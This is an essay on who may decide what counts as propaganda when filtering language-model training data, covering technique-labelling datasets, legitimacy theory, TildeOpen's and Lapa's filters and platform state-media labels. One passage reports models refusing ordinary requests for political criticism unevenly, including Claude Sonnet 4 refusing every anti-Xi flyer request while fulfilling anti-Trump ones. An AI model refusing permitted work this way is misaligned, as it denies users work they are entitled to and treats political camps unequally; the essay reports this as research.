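- Glittering generalities are virtue words such as "freedom" and "progress".
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as a church or a nation.
- Testimonial links an idea to a person or institution that the audience likes.
- Plain folks is a leader's pose as an ordinary person.
- Card stacking overstates some facts and leaves out others.
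- Band wagon tells people that everybody else has already joined.

The list spread quickly. *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices* (Sproule, 2001) cites an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years. Students at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

The Institute's general definition was also neutral, but very broad. As Bauer (2024) recounts in *Glittering Generalities*, it covered any expression of opinion deliberately designed to influence others towards a predetermined end. That includes most political speech, so the Institute had to separate "good" propaganda from "bad". The historian Charles Beard, a member of its board, objected to a draft by saying "You are not God" and proposed conformity to democratic principles as the only test. The Institute then counted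 the right to organise for better working conditions among those principles. Congress had protected collective bargaining only two years earlier, and many Americans who opposed it also believed in democracy. Bernays mocked the project in 1937, denying that "you can use a sieve and drain away propaganda, leaving nuggets of truth", which is close to what a corpus filter is meant to do.

The choice of targets caused more trouble. In a 1939 letter, Hadley Cantril, another board member, reported constant criticism that the Institute analysed only reactionary propaganda. Miller usually answered that at least 90% of propaganda was reactionary. A month after the letter, the Institute published an issue on Communist propaganda, despite protests from a colleague who feared it would help a congressional committee that was attacking liberals as Communists. The seven devices gave readers a way to examine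 a text but no way to choose which texts to examine. A developer must also make that choice when drawing a sample for labelling.

War in Europe made even-handedness unpopular. The Institute pointed out self-serving language from Britain as well as Nazi Germany, and the columnist Max Lerner complained that it was spreading a "universal skepticism" that helped Hitler. In its farewell issue of 1942, the Institute explained that opponents of the government could misuse dispassionate analysis during a war. Miller privately explained that the money had run out. The Institute stayed dormant during the war and formally closed in 1950, according to SNAC's archive record *Institute for Propaganda Analysis*.

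Sproule thinks the devices lost favour mainly because liberals moved from isolationism to interventionism. Bauer thinks the Institute had political aims from the start, and cites a letter in which Filene asked for real "propaganda" against pressure groups instead of a "scientific" movement. Both accounts could be true. A developer who applies a list of techniques evenly should expect Lerner's complaint, because the list will flag text that their own staff and customers agree with.

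### From seven devices to labelled techniques

Computer scientists revived the idea in 2019, when Giovanni Da San Martino and colleagues marked phrases in news articles that used any of 18 propaganda techniques. Their list included name calling, bandwagon and "flag-waving", Miller's earlier name for transfer. SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, used a version with 14 techniques in 2020 and one with 23 in 2023.

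This improved on labelling by source. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) describes an older collection of 51,000 articles whose makers labelled every article from a flagged website as propaganda.

The weakness of technique lists is that they can count too much text as propaganda. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) labels about 48,000 news passages and social media posts in Arabic and English for 23 techniques. An item counts as propaganda if it contains at least one, as 28.0% of the English items and 63.7% of the Arabic ones do. These figures don't allow a fair comparison of the two languages, because the Arabic items are longer and include thousands of posts about the Israeli–Palestinian war. Still, a definition that covers more than a quarter of the sentences in a sample of English news is too broad for deciding what to delete.

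The rule becomes much broader when a developer applies it to whole documents. If each sentence independently has a probability *p* of containing a technique, an article of *n* sentences contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 20-sentence article, that is 99.9% when *p* is 28% and 64% when *p* is 5%. The true figures would be lower because techniques cluster in some articles, but a developer who flags any article with a single technique would still remove a large part of the news. Kmainasi and colleagues recommend their models as an aid to trained human reviewers and warn that others could use such systems to suppress criticism and satire.

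These projects also label something different from what they define. *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026) defines propaganda as a "systematic and deliberate operation", then detects it with the SemEval 2020 labels, which record nothing about operations or deliberateness. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines propaganda as media bias that somebody uses intentionally to support a narrative. Under that definition, one of two identical sentences could be propaganda and the other not, and no labeller could tell which was which. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026), which covers Indian news, calls the 20 items on its list "persuasive techniques", a better name for what such labels measure.

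### Whether a different word helps

Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" almost entirely and write "state-coordinated media" instead. They acknowledge that scholars would call the Chinese material they studied propaganda, but say that people sometimes use the word as a "political cudgel" against opposing media. *Politics and Propaganda*, by contrast, argues that replacing the word with milder ones such as "persuasion" makes propaganda harder to notice.

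The new term has the advantage of describing something a researcher can check. A defender and a critic of the Chinese government could agree that a newspaper printed a government script. They would still disagree about whether to remove the article, and whether a filter should target Chinese government scripts but not US government press releases that local papers print unchanged.

A definition based on whether an outlet is "state-controlled" shifts the dispute to whoever classifies the outlets. State Media Monitor reclassified Voice of America's parent agency from independent to controlled in 2025. Li, Haider and colleagues use the new label and count 58.3% of the English-language American state media pages in their dataset as controlled. None of the same pages would have counted under the 2024 label.

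Tonneau and colleagues use "narrative support", which avoids judging the author's motives. They turned 20 pro-Kremlin narratives into yes-or-no questions, and a page supports a narrative if it clearly answers yes. Some questions concern crude falsehoods, such as the claim that Ukraine is part of Russia and not a state. But another is whether European foreign policy has moral double standards, and many people with no sympathy for the Kremlin would say it does. A filter built on that question would remove an opinion because a government shares it. Tonneau and colleagues call their construct contestable, and their labellers disagreed most on questions of interpretation.

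A legal definition would also be open to dispute, since it reflects the judgment of the government that wrote it. A narrower term is still worth using, because it separates describing a document from deciding whether to remove it. The developer then has to defend the removal openly instead of relying on the bad reputation of the word "propaganda".

### Writing the definition down

The wording of a definition matters most when it changes the concept. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans and four language models different definitions of bias and had them rate news articles on a six-point scale. People's average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same concept mostly made little difference. The choice of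 concept accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's ratings of linguistic bias, and less for other kinds of bias. But the models' ratings generally shifted roughly 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's, which matters because developers often use models as labellers.

A usable definition therefore needs more than a sentence about manipulation. It should contain:

- The unit that labellers judge, and how much of a document has to qualify before the whole document counts.
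- The property they are looking for, in terms they can check.
- The evidence they may use, such as the text alone, the outlet's owner or other copies of the article.
- Rules for quotation, irony, refutation and reports that present both sides.
- An "undecided" answer, so that nobody has to guess at intent.
- Counterexamples that resemble propaganda but do not meet the definition.

The instructions for *SWARM* are a good model in several respects. Labellers must judge the content, not the source, and count irony as non-support. A page that quotes Russian officials without context or counterargument counts as support. The examples include two articles about a "multipolar" world, a favourite theme of Russian diplomacy, and only one of them supports the narrative.

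Such near misses are more useful than an unrelated page about gardening, because the smaller language models that Tonneau and colleagues tested tended to treat any page on the right topic as support. The examples should also include at least one counterexample from a hostile government and at least one positive example from the developer's own government.

A developer could write: "Flag a document if at least half of it reproduces text that a government wrote or ordered outlets to publish, and if its subject is elections, war or foreign relations. Apply this to every government. Do not flag a longer report that quotes such text." Under this definition, the developer would remove the Voice of America editorial and keep the BBC report, the party leaflet and the health poster. The Xinhua flood report and the false RT story would also stay, even if a government scripted them, because floods and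 fuel shortages are not on the list of subjects.

Many developers would dislike that result. They could add a separate category for false claims, with its own fact-checking rule and counterexamples. Adding energy to the list of subjects would cover the RT story only if somebody found a government script behind it, and if the definition didn't require a script, developers would have to guess at intent again.

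## Setting the tests for a legitimate decision-maker

A written definition lets people check whether a label is correct, but not whether the person who wrote the definition had any right to act on it. Suppose a company flags a Voice of America editorial on sanctions because it states the American government's view, which the company's definition covers. The broadcaster's editor could accept the label and still question the company's right to decide what a model learns about sanctions.

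The editor is asking about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds people who disagree with it. Nyrup (2021), in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, uses two examples to distinguish right decisions from legitimate ones. An observer can accept a fair trial's acquittal while believing the defendant is guilty. A dictator who sends food to famine victims does the right thing but has no right to rule. Still, a procedure that keeps producing terrible results loses its legitimacy.

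Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, argues that people who hold power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it and who gave it to them. A developer whose propaganda labels are all correct has justified only what it uses its power for. If nothing constrains the developer, nobody could stop it from getting next year's labels wrong. A developer that settles a political dispute alone also treats everyone else as less fit to judge. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions about posts. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but thinks it lacks authority because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

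Some writers, such as Abiri (2026) in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, instead use "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish this belief from having the right to rule. Belief is a poor test of a corpus filter because few of the people affected know the filter exists, so a lack of complaints is little evidence of legitimacy.

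### Who a corpus filter affects

A filter affects the model's users, the writers whose text it removes and the people whom that text describes. Users get answers shaped by gaps they can't see. Writers lose whatever influence their work would have had on the model. The people described may never use a chatbot. For example, an occupier's news might describe the residents of an occupied town as grateful, while almost no other news mentions the town. If the developer keeps those articles, the model may repeat a lie about the residents, and if it removes them, the model may have no information about the town. The residents might disagree about which is worse.

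Requiring everyone's consent would not work. Nyrup argues, about health data, that one stubborn person should not be able to deprive everybody else of a large benefit, and here propagandists would also have a veto. Simple majority rule is no better. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists at first resisted the reporting of infections by name because they risked discrimination that most people did not. A majority of a chatbot's users might likewise vote to remove a minority's newspapers from its training data.

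### Standards from political theory

*Who decides who goes first?* (2025), on rationing health care, recommends settling the requirements of a fair decision before choosing who makes it. This is good advice for filtering training data too, because anyone who starts with a favourite candidate will be tempted to write tests that the candidate passes.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf judged institutions by input and output. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, explains input as citizens' participation in making the rules, and output as how well the rules solve problems. Schmidt adds "throughput", the quality of the process in between, including its transparency and openness to consultation. According to Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, scholars often assume that good results can offset a lack of participation,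 or the reverse. Good procedure can't make up for poor results or a lack of participation, but bad procedure can discredit even good results and wide participation. A laboratory with an excellent review committee would still have to show that its filter improves the model, or that the people affected had a say.

Democracies delegate some decisions to courts and central banks, as Moravcsik and Sangiovanni recount in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU*, but this doesn't show that good results alone make a decision-maker legitimate. Legislatures gave those bodies their powers, and anyone can look up the inflation rate to judge a central bank's results. No legislature asked a developer to filter out propaganda, and the studies of Chinese state media did not measure how removing it would affect a model.

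The American philosopher John Rawls held, in Lazar's summary, that a state may coerce its citizens only under a constitution whose essentials they cannot reasonably reject. His related idea of public reason is that officials should justify basic political decisions in terms that citizens with different religions and philosophies could accept. Such citizens could accept "a ministry ordered two hundred newspapers to print this text" as a reason to call a text propaganda, but not "this text helps our enemies". A weakness of the standard is that a developer could dismiss any camp by calling it unreasonable. Rawls left the word "reasonable" vague on purpose, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.

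Norman Daniels and James Sabin worked on a problem closer to the developer's. Their framework, accountability for reasonableness, began with American health maintenance organisations, according to *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting*. These are insurers that must refuse some treatments, and their patients do not elect them. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026) describes the aim as letting those who lose from a decision accept the moral authority of those who made it. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions:

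- The decision-makers publish their reasons.
- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant, even if they weighed them differently.
- People can challenge a decision and have it revised.
- Somebody enforces the other three conditions.

According to *The ethical canary* (2024), critics answer that nobody has defined what makes a reason "relevant", and that people disagree about fair procedures as well as fair results. The third condition is also harder for a corpus filter to meet, because authors, unlike most patients, never learn of the decision.

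Buchanan and Keohane ask what could make an institution without voters, such as the World Trade Organization, legitimate. They require the continuing consent of democratic states. They don't require the consent of every state, because that would give tyrannies a veto, or global democracy, because no worldwide political community exists to exercise it. The institution must also avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and follow its own rules. It must give outsiders enough information to dispute its conduct and even its goals. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds this information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, in which case buyers may fairly assume the worst.

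### Six tests for any candidate

Together these theories suggest six tests for anyone who proposes to decide what counts as propaganda.

| Test | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Do users, authors and the people described have a say, or a representative they accept? | Engineers in one country decide for thirty others |
| Competence | Can the candidate read the language and recognise a government script? | Labellers rely on rough translations |
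| Shareable reasons | Could opposing camps accept the reasons as relevant? | "This outlet is hostile to our country" |
| Equal treatment | Does the same rule apply to every government and party? | The filter exempts an ally's scripts |
| Openness to challenge | Can outsiders see the rule, dispute it and get it changed? | The blocklist is secret |
| Independence | Does the candidate gain from the result? | A ministry rates the newspapers that criticise it |

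A promise of equal treatment is hard to keep. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. A developer that sells to governments would face a similar temptation. It could also be accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long been accountable to its largest donors, but this did little for the people its projects affected. A developer may similarly answer to investors and large customers.

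The tests also conflict. Many of the people who know a government's propaganda best are exiles, its targets or officials of a rival state, so competent candidates are often not independent. Representation can damage equal treatment if the majority dislikes a minority's press. Probably no candidate will pass all six tests, so it is sensible to use them the way Buchanan and Keohane use their criteria of injustice, benefit and integrity. In their account, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more criteria it meets and the better it meets them.

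### Whether a developer may edit as a newspaper does

A private developer could object that none of this applies to it. A newspaper editor prints some articles, refuses others and owes the rejected writers no hearing. Readers who dislike the selection can buy another paper. American courts protect this kind of choice, including companies' moderation of posts. Lazar's theory also allows such choices, because people may decide as they like within a domain that is properly theirs alone. A church that trains a chatbot on texts it chooses seems to be acting within such a domain.

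The comparison fits a general-purpose chatbot less well. A newspaper prints its name on the front page, and regular readers learn to allow for its politics. A language model separates claims from their sources. Hendrix (2026) stresses this point from the Chinese state media study in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*. Users can't allow for a filter they have never heard of. Editors, unlike developers filtering a corpus, also usually know what they are rejecting.

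Competition does less to correct bias in chatbots than in newspapers. Fisher and colleagues describe an ideal of "neutrality through diversity", in which many biased systems balance one another, as newspapers are supposed to. They don't think it exists yet, because most of today's models lean liberal and users would need to know each system's leanings. If several developers also use the same open corpus or public classifier, a user who switches chatbots may find the same material missing.

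Even where the analogy fits, it doesn't prove as much as the developer needs. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish being morally permitted to act from having authority that others should recognise. A developer may be free to train on whatever it likes, but nobody else has to accept its labels as fair. It has little to prove if it openly calls the corpus its own editorial selection, but if it advertises a model free of propaganda, it is claiming to have judged fairly between political camps and should have to do well on the tests.

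### Whether a few developers hold public power

Critics of the newspaper analogy reply that a handful of companies serving over a billion people hold something closer to public power. Abiri argues that fair procedures inside a platform or AI company can't replace authorisation by a political community. Lazar adds that governing does not require laws or threats. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual city whose software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its residents never obey or break a law, but they could still ask who chose what to forbid. A corpus filter is similar because it gives users no order to refuse.

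Developers' power is limited, as their defenders rightly point out. Nobody has to use a chatbot, one that searches the web can still find the removed articles, and a single filter may change a model's answers very little. But these limits weaken as fewer companies serve more people. It seems reasonable to demand more of a developer as its reach grows, and very little of a student training a small model.

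Abiri's remedy is for AI rules to come from institutions that a community already treats as authoritative, or at least from arrangements that include them. This is attractive on most subjects, but on propaganda it gives a large role to governments, which produce much of the disputed material and so do badly on the test of independence. One country's institutions would also decide for users in many others. The standard for institutions without voters fits this situation better, but a company falls short of it too, because democratic states have not consented to its role as they did to the World Trade Organization's. A company's claim to legitimacy would have to rest on the benefits it provides, on keeping to its own rules and on letting outsiders check its work.

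### Whether to leave the corpus unfiltered

If every candidate is flawed, perhaps nobody should decide what counts as propaganda, and developers should leave political text alone. This would avoid mistaken removals and arguments over definitions, and a company could state the policy in one sentence.

A web crawl over-represents whoever publishes most and blocks crawlers least, so it is not a neutral sample of what people think. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,369 news sites rated highly for accuracy with those of 710 rated very poorly. Site owners use this file to say which crawlers may visit.

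| Sites with a valid robots.txt file | Reputable | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Shut out at least one AI crawler completely | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named | 15.5 | 0.77 |

In September 2023, only 23% of reputable sites blocked an AI crawler. Between 40% and 50% now restrict Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites. The comparison is limited because the ratings come from one private organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, and the researchers left out sites with middling ratings. Crawlers can also ignore a site's robots.txt file, and misinformation is not the same as propaganda. But the pattern is consistent with the near-disappearance of independent public broadcasters from English web crawls after they began blocking crawlers.

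Governments also shape a crawl by what they suppress. China bans Wikipedia, whose Chinese edition has 1.3 million entries, while Baidu Baike, a government-backed alternative, has 27 million (Yang, 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). Censors also delete text, and fear keeps some authors from writing at all. In *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, Zuckerman reports that Hannah Waight, a lead author of the Chinese state media study, rejects the idea that AI learns neutrally from the internet. A public promise never to filter could make matters worse. Hendrix relays the researchers' warning that political actors may publish more for the chance to influence models, and such a promise would guarantee their text a place in the corpus.

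Leaving the corpus unfiltered is therefore also the developer's decision. But the bias of a crawl doesn't give anyone the right to correct it, and no filter can restore what censors deleted or publishers withheld. Not filtering works best as a default. If a developer can't find a decision-maker who does reasonably well on the six tests, it should keep the text and look for missing sources to add.

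### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Filtering and not filtering both favour somebody, which fits Fisher and colleagues' argument that complete political neutrality is impossible. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position, and doing nothing favours the stronger side. Even if a decision were neutral, nobody could confirm it, because its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are partly hidden. Human biases also enter a model through its data. But Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight techniques for getting closer to it.

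Most of the techniques concern a chatbot's answers, but some also apply to a corpus. One is "uniform neutrality", which means that an answer should stay about the same when only the background facts change, such as which state the user lives in. Fisher and colleagues write this as *M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*), where *M* is the system, *x* is a question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background facts. A propaganda classifier could meet a similar condition, *s*(*d* | *A*) ≈ *s*(*d* | *B*), where *s* is the score it gives document *d* when the government named in the text is *A* or *B*. Another technique is to publish a system's known leanings in a "political nutrition label", which for a corpus could list what the filter removed from each country's press.

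A rule that treats governments alike can still remove more articles from one than from another. Fisher and colleagues accept that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints. If one government scripts ten times as many articles as another, an even-handed rule against scripted articles will remove about ten times as many of its articles. A biased classifier could produce the same totals, so a developer has to find out which one caused them.

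A developer could also use the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree as an excuse, answering every complaint by saying that perfect neutrality is impossible. This is harder to do when the filter is compared with the available alternatives, including a narrower rule, a different labeller and no filter at all. If one of them would clearly treat the camps more evenly without unreasonable drawbacks, the developer needs a good reason not to adopt it.

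## Leaving the decision to the laboratory

The team that trains a model is the obvious candidate to decide what counts as propaganda. Its engineers already run the other filters, they can see the whole corpus, and somebody has to settle the question before training starts. Few laboratories have described such a decision in public. The fullest account concerns TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages. Its makers, at the Latvian company Tilde, removed Russian text that they regarded as propaganda.

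### TildeOpen's filter, step by step

Tilde took most of its text from open collections such as CulturaX and FineWeb-2. Bergmanis and colleagues examined the 300 most common domains in each language, then applied public blocklists and some of their own. The blocklists covered every language and included Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network, and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. The researchers regard the blocking as a legal duty, not an editorial choice, though whether sanctions on broadcasters bind a company that trains a model is a separate question.

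They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic. They did this with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method from 2003.

The method works from word counts alone. It assumes that every document mixes several topics and that each topic makes some words more likely than others, as a football topic does with "goal" and "referee". The chance of finding word *w* in document *d* is then a sum over all topics *k*:

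P(*w* | *d*) = Σₖ P(*w* | *k*) × P(*k* | *d*)

The program searches for the 200 topics that best explain the counts. Nobody specifies the topics in advance, so a person has to read each topic's most likely words to work out what it is about.

Finally, the researchers removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This took out about 5% of the Russian documents, which would be ten clusters if all were the same size. The researchers named the four subjects but didn't list the keywords, so an outsider can't tell whether "history" meant only the Second World War or also medieval trade.

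Russian was still the fifth-largest human language in the corpus, with 77.5 billion tokens. If the removed documents were of average length, they held about 4 billion tokens, slightly more than all the Macedonian text Tilde had.

### Why Tilde singled out Russian

Bergmanis and colleagues argue mainly from Russian law. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison. A wider ban on what the state calls LGBT propaganda has made it illegal to contradict the official view of gay people. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so pages on these subjects tend to repeat the permitted view, regardless of what Russians privately think.

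This is a better reason than "the text is hostile to us" because anyone can read the laws, and a critic of NATO could accept that a threat of prison distorts what people publish. But it justifies a smaller filter than the one Tilde built. The laws date from 2022 and later, while web corpora contain many older pages, for which the researchers mention no exception. Many people also write in Russian outside Russia. Roughly a third of Latvia's residents speak mainly Russian at home, and Meduza, an independent Russian news site, works from Riga.

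The argument should also apply to other languages. Bergmanis and colleagues write that people can express a plurality of views in the media environments behind the rest of their corpus, which includes 35.6 billion tokens of Turkish. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, notes in *Tech platforms struggle to label state-controlled media* (2020) that it has documented the erosion of independent news in Turkey through imprisonment and censorship. Turkish text may not need a filter, but a developer who gives legal suppression as the reason for filtering text ought to check it too.

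Tilde's independence is also open to question. The EU and Latvia's recovery plan helped pay for the project, and the EU and Latvia both support Ukraine in the war. Nothing suggests that either asked for the filter, but a Russian-speaking critic would hardly see a Latvian company with this funding as neutral. Tilde is probably a more competent judge than a distant American company would be, because it specialises in the region's languages.

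### What a topic rule removes

Latent Dirichlet allocation ignores word order. "Russia, not Ukraine, started the war" and "Ukraine, not Russia, started the war" contain the same words, so the method treats them as identical. Longer texts differ more, but an anti-war essay and a state broadcast about the same battle still share most of their distinctive vocabulary, so a rule that removes the whole cluster removes both.

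The rule may therefore do more harm to dissent than to propaganda. The state can publish its view of the war thousands of times, while opponents publish theirs at personal risk, and some of their pages are the only record of an event in Russian. On LGBT subjects, the researchers wanted to keep out hate speech, but the rule would also exclude advice written for gay teenagers. It leaves the model with less Russian text on these subjects, and Russian law has a similar effect on what people can read.

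Nobody has published a count of the dissenting documents that Tilde removed. Search results that Tonneau and colleagues collected on 20 pro-Kremlin narratives give a rough idea. Of the Russian-language pages, 36% supported the narrative, and the other 64% debunked it, presented both sides, took no position or concerned something else. Deleting all these pages would therefore remove almost two others for each one that supported the Kremlin's line. The ratio in Tilde's clusters could be quite different, since search results differ from a web crawl. Tilde had also already blocked many propaganda sites, which probably lowered the share of supporting pages among the rest.

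Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge some of the drawbacks of strict filtering. They write that it may have lost "societal and cultural nuances", for example from forums, and warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. But they did not test the model for political bias, and they write that computing costs ruled out meaningful comparisons between versions of it. So there is no evidence about whether the filter made the model better, made it worse or had no effect.

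They say they did not test because most bias tests are in English and reflect American society, and machine translation would not fix this. That is a fair excuse for 34 languages, but a weaker one for a filter that targets a single language and a few subjects. The Estonian propaganda benchmark, which includes questions in Russian, appeared after their paper. According to The Decoder, it covers 14 narratives with neutral, biased and manipulative questions. To use it, Tilde would first have to train its model to answer questions, since the released version only continues text.

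Two Russian speakers could have checked the removals without a benchmark by reading 200 of the removed documents, chosen at random, and counting how many were propaganda. A sample of that size would estimate the share of propaganda among all the removed documents to within about seven percentage points.

### What a narrower rule would need

If the problem is Russian law since 2022, as Tilde argues, the simplest improvement would be to limit the rule to pages published in Russia after the relevant law took effect. That would spare older writing and the exile press, but only if the developer could establish each page's date and publisher, and web pages often lack reliable information about either.

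A more precise rule would be to judge whether each document supports a specific claim, as Tonneau and colleagues did. Two annotators disagreed on 25% of documents when judging support for the claim that the Russian economy can prosper despite sanctions, but on only 5% for the claim that the Ukrainian army has a Nazi ideology. People, like language models, tend to see support in a text that only mentions a claim. A third annotator settled the disagreements and decided in 62% of them that the document did not support the claim.

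Judging each document also requires a capable model. GPT-5.4, the best model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of its flags were correct. A small classifier that they trained on their own labels found only 44% of the supporting pages, and 61% of its flags were correct, but it had only 388 supporting examples to learn from.

A large model is too expensive to run over a whole corpus, but a developer could solve this problem by using topic clusters to select documents for the model to read, instead of documents to delete. In Tilde's case, the large model would have had to read only one Russian document in twenty.

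| Rule | Supporting pages removed (of 360) | Other pages removed (of 640) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole cluster | 360 | 640 |
| Let GPT-5.4 judge each page | About 250 | About 90 |

The second rule lets about 110 supporting pages through but avoids removing about 550 others. GPT-5.4 did better in Russian than on average, so the actual trade-off might be more favourable. The developer would still have to defend the list of claims.

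### A Ukrainian classifier and an outside test

Bergmanis and colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody who had filtered propaganda out of a training corpus like this before, but a Ukrainian team had presented a model with a propaganda filter in 2025. About 15 volunteers built the model, Lapa, by training Google's Gemma 3 further on Ukrainian text.

Project lead Yuriy Paniv explains the method in dev.ua's interview *One and a half times faster than Gemma 3*. The team started with pairs of propaganda claims and counterarguments from VoxCheck, a Ukrainian fact-checking project. They used other language models to generate more pairs and developed a classifier that estimates how true or false a text is. They then ran the classifier over their pretraining text and removed what it identified as propaganda. Later they used the pairs to teach Lapa to answer questions about these claims.

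This filter judges documents one by one, so an anti-war essay could survive. It treats falsehood and propaganda as the same thing, so it would let through a true but one-sided article. Lapa's makers were also unusually open. According to the Lapa LLM release page, they published about 25 datasets and their filtering methods, and their tests on propaganda questions showed that the filtering was effective.

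An outside test gave a very different result. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Lapa with Gemma 3 and two other models built on it. One was Saiga, made for Russian speakers, and the other was MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute made for Ukrainian. For each of ten disputes about the war, such as whether Ukraine has a Nazi regime, they asked each model how likely each of two opposing positions was to be right. These are the averages for detailed questions in Russian.

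| Model | Probability given to the position that the researchers consider factual |
|---|---|
| Saiga | 78% |
| MamayLM | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 70% |
| Lapa | 50.5% |

On the "Nazi regime" question, Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%. Both models' answers listed similar facts, but Saiga's described the Kremlin's arguments as propaganda, while Lapa's presented them as a legitimate side in a historical debate. Lapa also scored 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian and 9.5 points below it in English.

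By Paniv's figures, Lapa's team added 35 billion tokens to a model that Google had already trained on 6 trillion. Their filter could not remove anything from Google's text, so it would be wrong to conclude that the filter backfired. Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa, when asked in Russian, may rely on what Gemma learned from Russian sources. They also suspect that Lapa's new text contained little political argument, so the model had few rebuttals to draw on. The second explanation should worry anyone who filters by topic, though the researchers did not check it against Lapa's published data.

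The percentages are also an unreliable measure. In one case Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was much stronger, then gave that position 35%. But the contrast with the team's own results is a good reason not to let a laboratory judge its filter alone.

### What the largest developers have disclosed

The largest developers have told the public much less than these two small teams. In August 2026, *Fortune* asked four companies about evidence that state media and foreign speech laws affect their models. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. None of this shows whether the companies filter political text, or how much state media they remove, if any.

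The few known facts don't settle the question either. DFRLab notes that Meta removes duplicates, filters its text and scores it for quality, but doesn't say whether any of these steps target politics. Anthropic has reported that its model Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. Such a test measures a finished model's answers, and a model could treat two parties evenly while knowing little about a war because its developer had filtered out text about it.

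Refusals are much easier to investigate. Meta's Oversight Board sent ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for a flyer against Donald Trump. The Board's researchers needed no help from the companies because refusals appear on the screen, but they could not have counted filtered documents in the same way.

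### xAI's plan to rewrite its corpus

On 20 June 2025 Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, announced that its model Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that the company would then retrain Grok on the result. He complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data, according to *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025). He also asked users of his social network X to send in "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, as The Decoder reports in *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*.

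Rewriting gives a laboratory more power than filtering does. A filter can only remove an article, and other accounts of the same event may remain. A rewritten article contains claims that its author never made. Grok's mistakes would also enter the corpus as corrections, and the next version would learn them as facts. The plan relied on one owner's idea of error, with suggestions from users who replied to him.

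xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, that October. Neither release shows whether the company ever trained a model on a rewritten corpus. Musk's announcement did at least let people object to the plan in advance, an opportunity that a quiet filter never gives them.

### How social platforms labelled state media

Social platforms, which are also private companies, have made similar decisions in public for years. In June 2020 Facebook began to label outlets as state-controlled. Its own staff made the decisions after consulting more than 65 experts (Gleicher, 2020, *Labeling State-Controlled Media On Facebook*). The label applied to outlets "wholly or partially under the editorial control" of their government. To decide, staff looked at ownership, funding, newsroom leadership, editorial guidelines and complaints procedures.

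To prove its independence, an outlet needed a law protecting it, internal safeguards, and an outside assessment confirming that both worked. It could also appeal. These standards are demanding but clear, and far more detailed than a list of four subjects. But they put the burden of proof on the outlet, and a good newspaper in a country without such a law could not meet them.

Facebook labelled about 200 pages at first, including those of Sputnik, Press TV and Xinhua. *Facebook to apply state media labels on Russian, Chinese outlets* (Paul, 2020) reports that the company labelled no American outlets because it judged even those run by the US government to be editorially independent. Two months later, however, CPJ reported that a divisive new appointment at Voice of America's parent agency had raised fears of political interference. Sally-Ann Wilson, who heads an association of public broadcasters,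 warned that a new government can change an outlet's independence overnight.

Facebook's labels led to more disputes than proven errors. Lobbying by media outlets helped delay the policy. Maffick, a video company, sued for defamation over its label, although CNN had reported that the company received money from a subsidiary of RT. The Qatari-funded broadcaster Al Jazeera had no label on Facebook but objected to the term "state-controlled" in case it got one later. They could all object because they could see the labels or the policy. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did not track whether labels made readers better informed.

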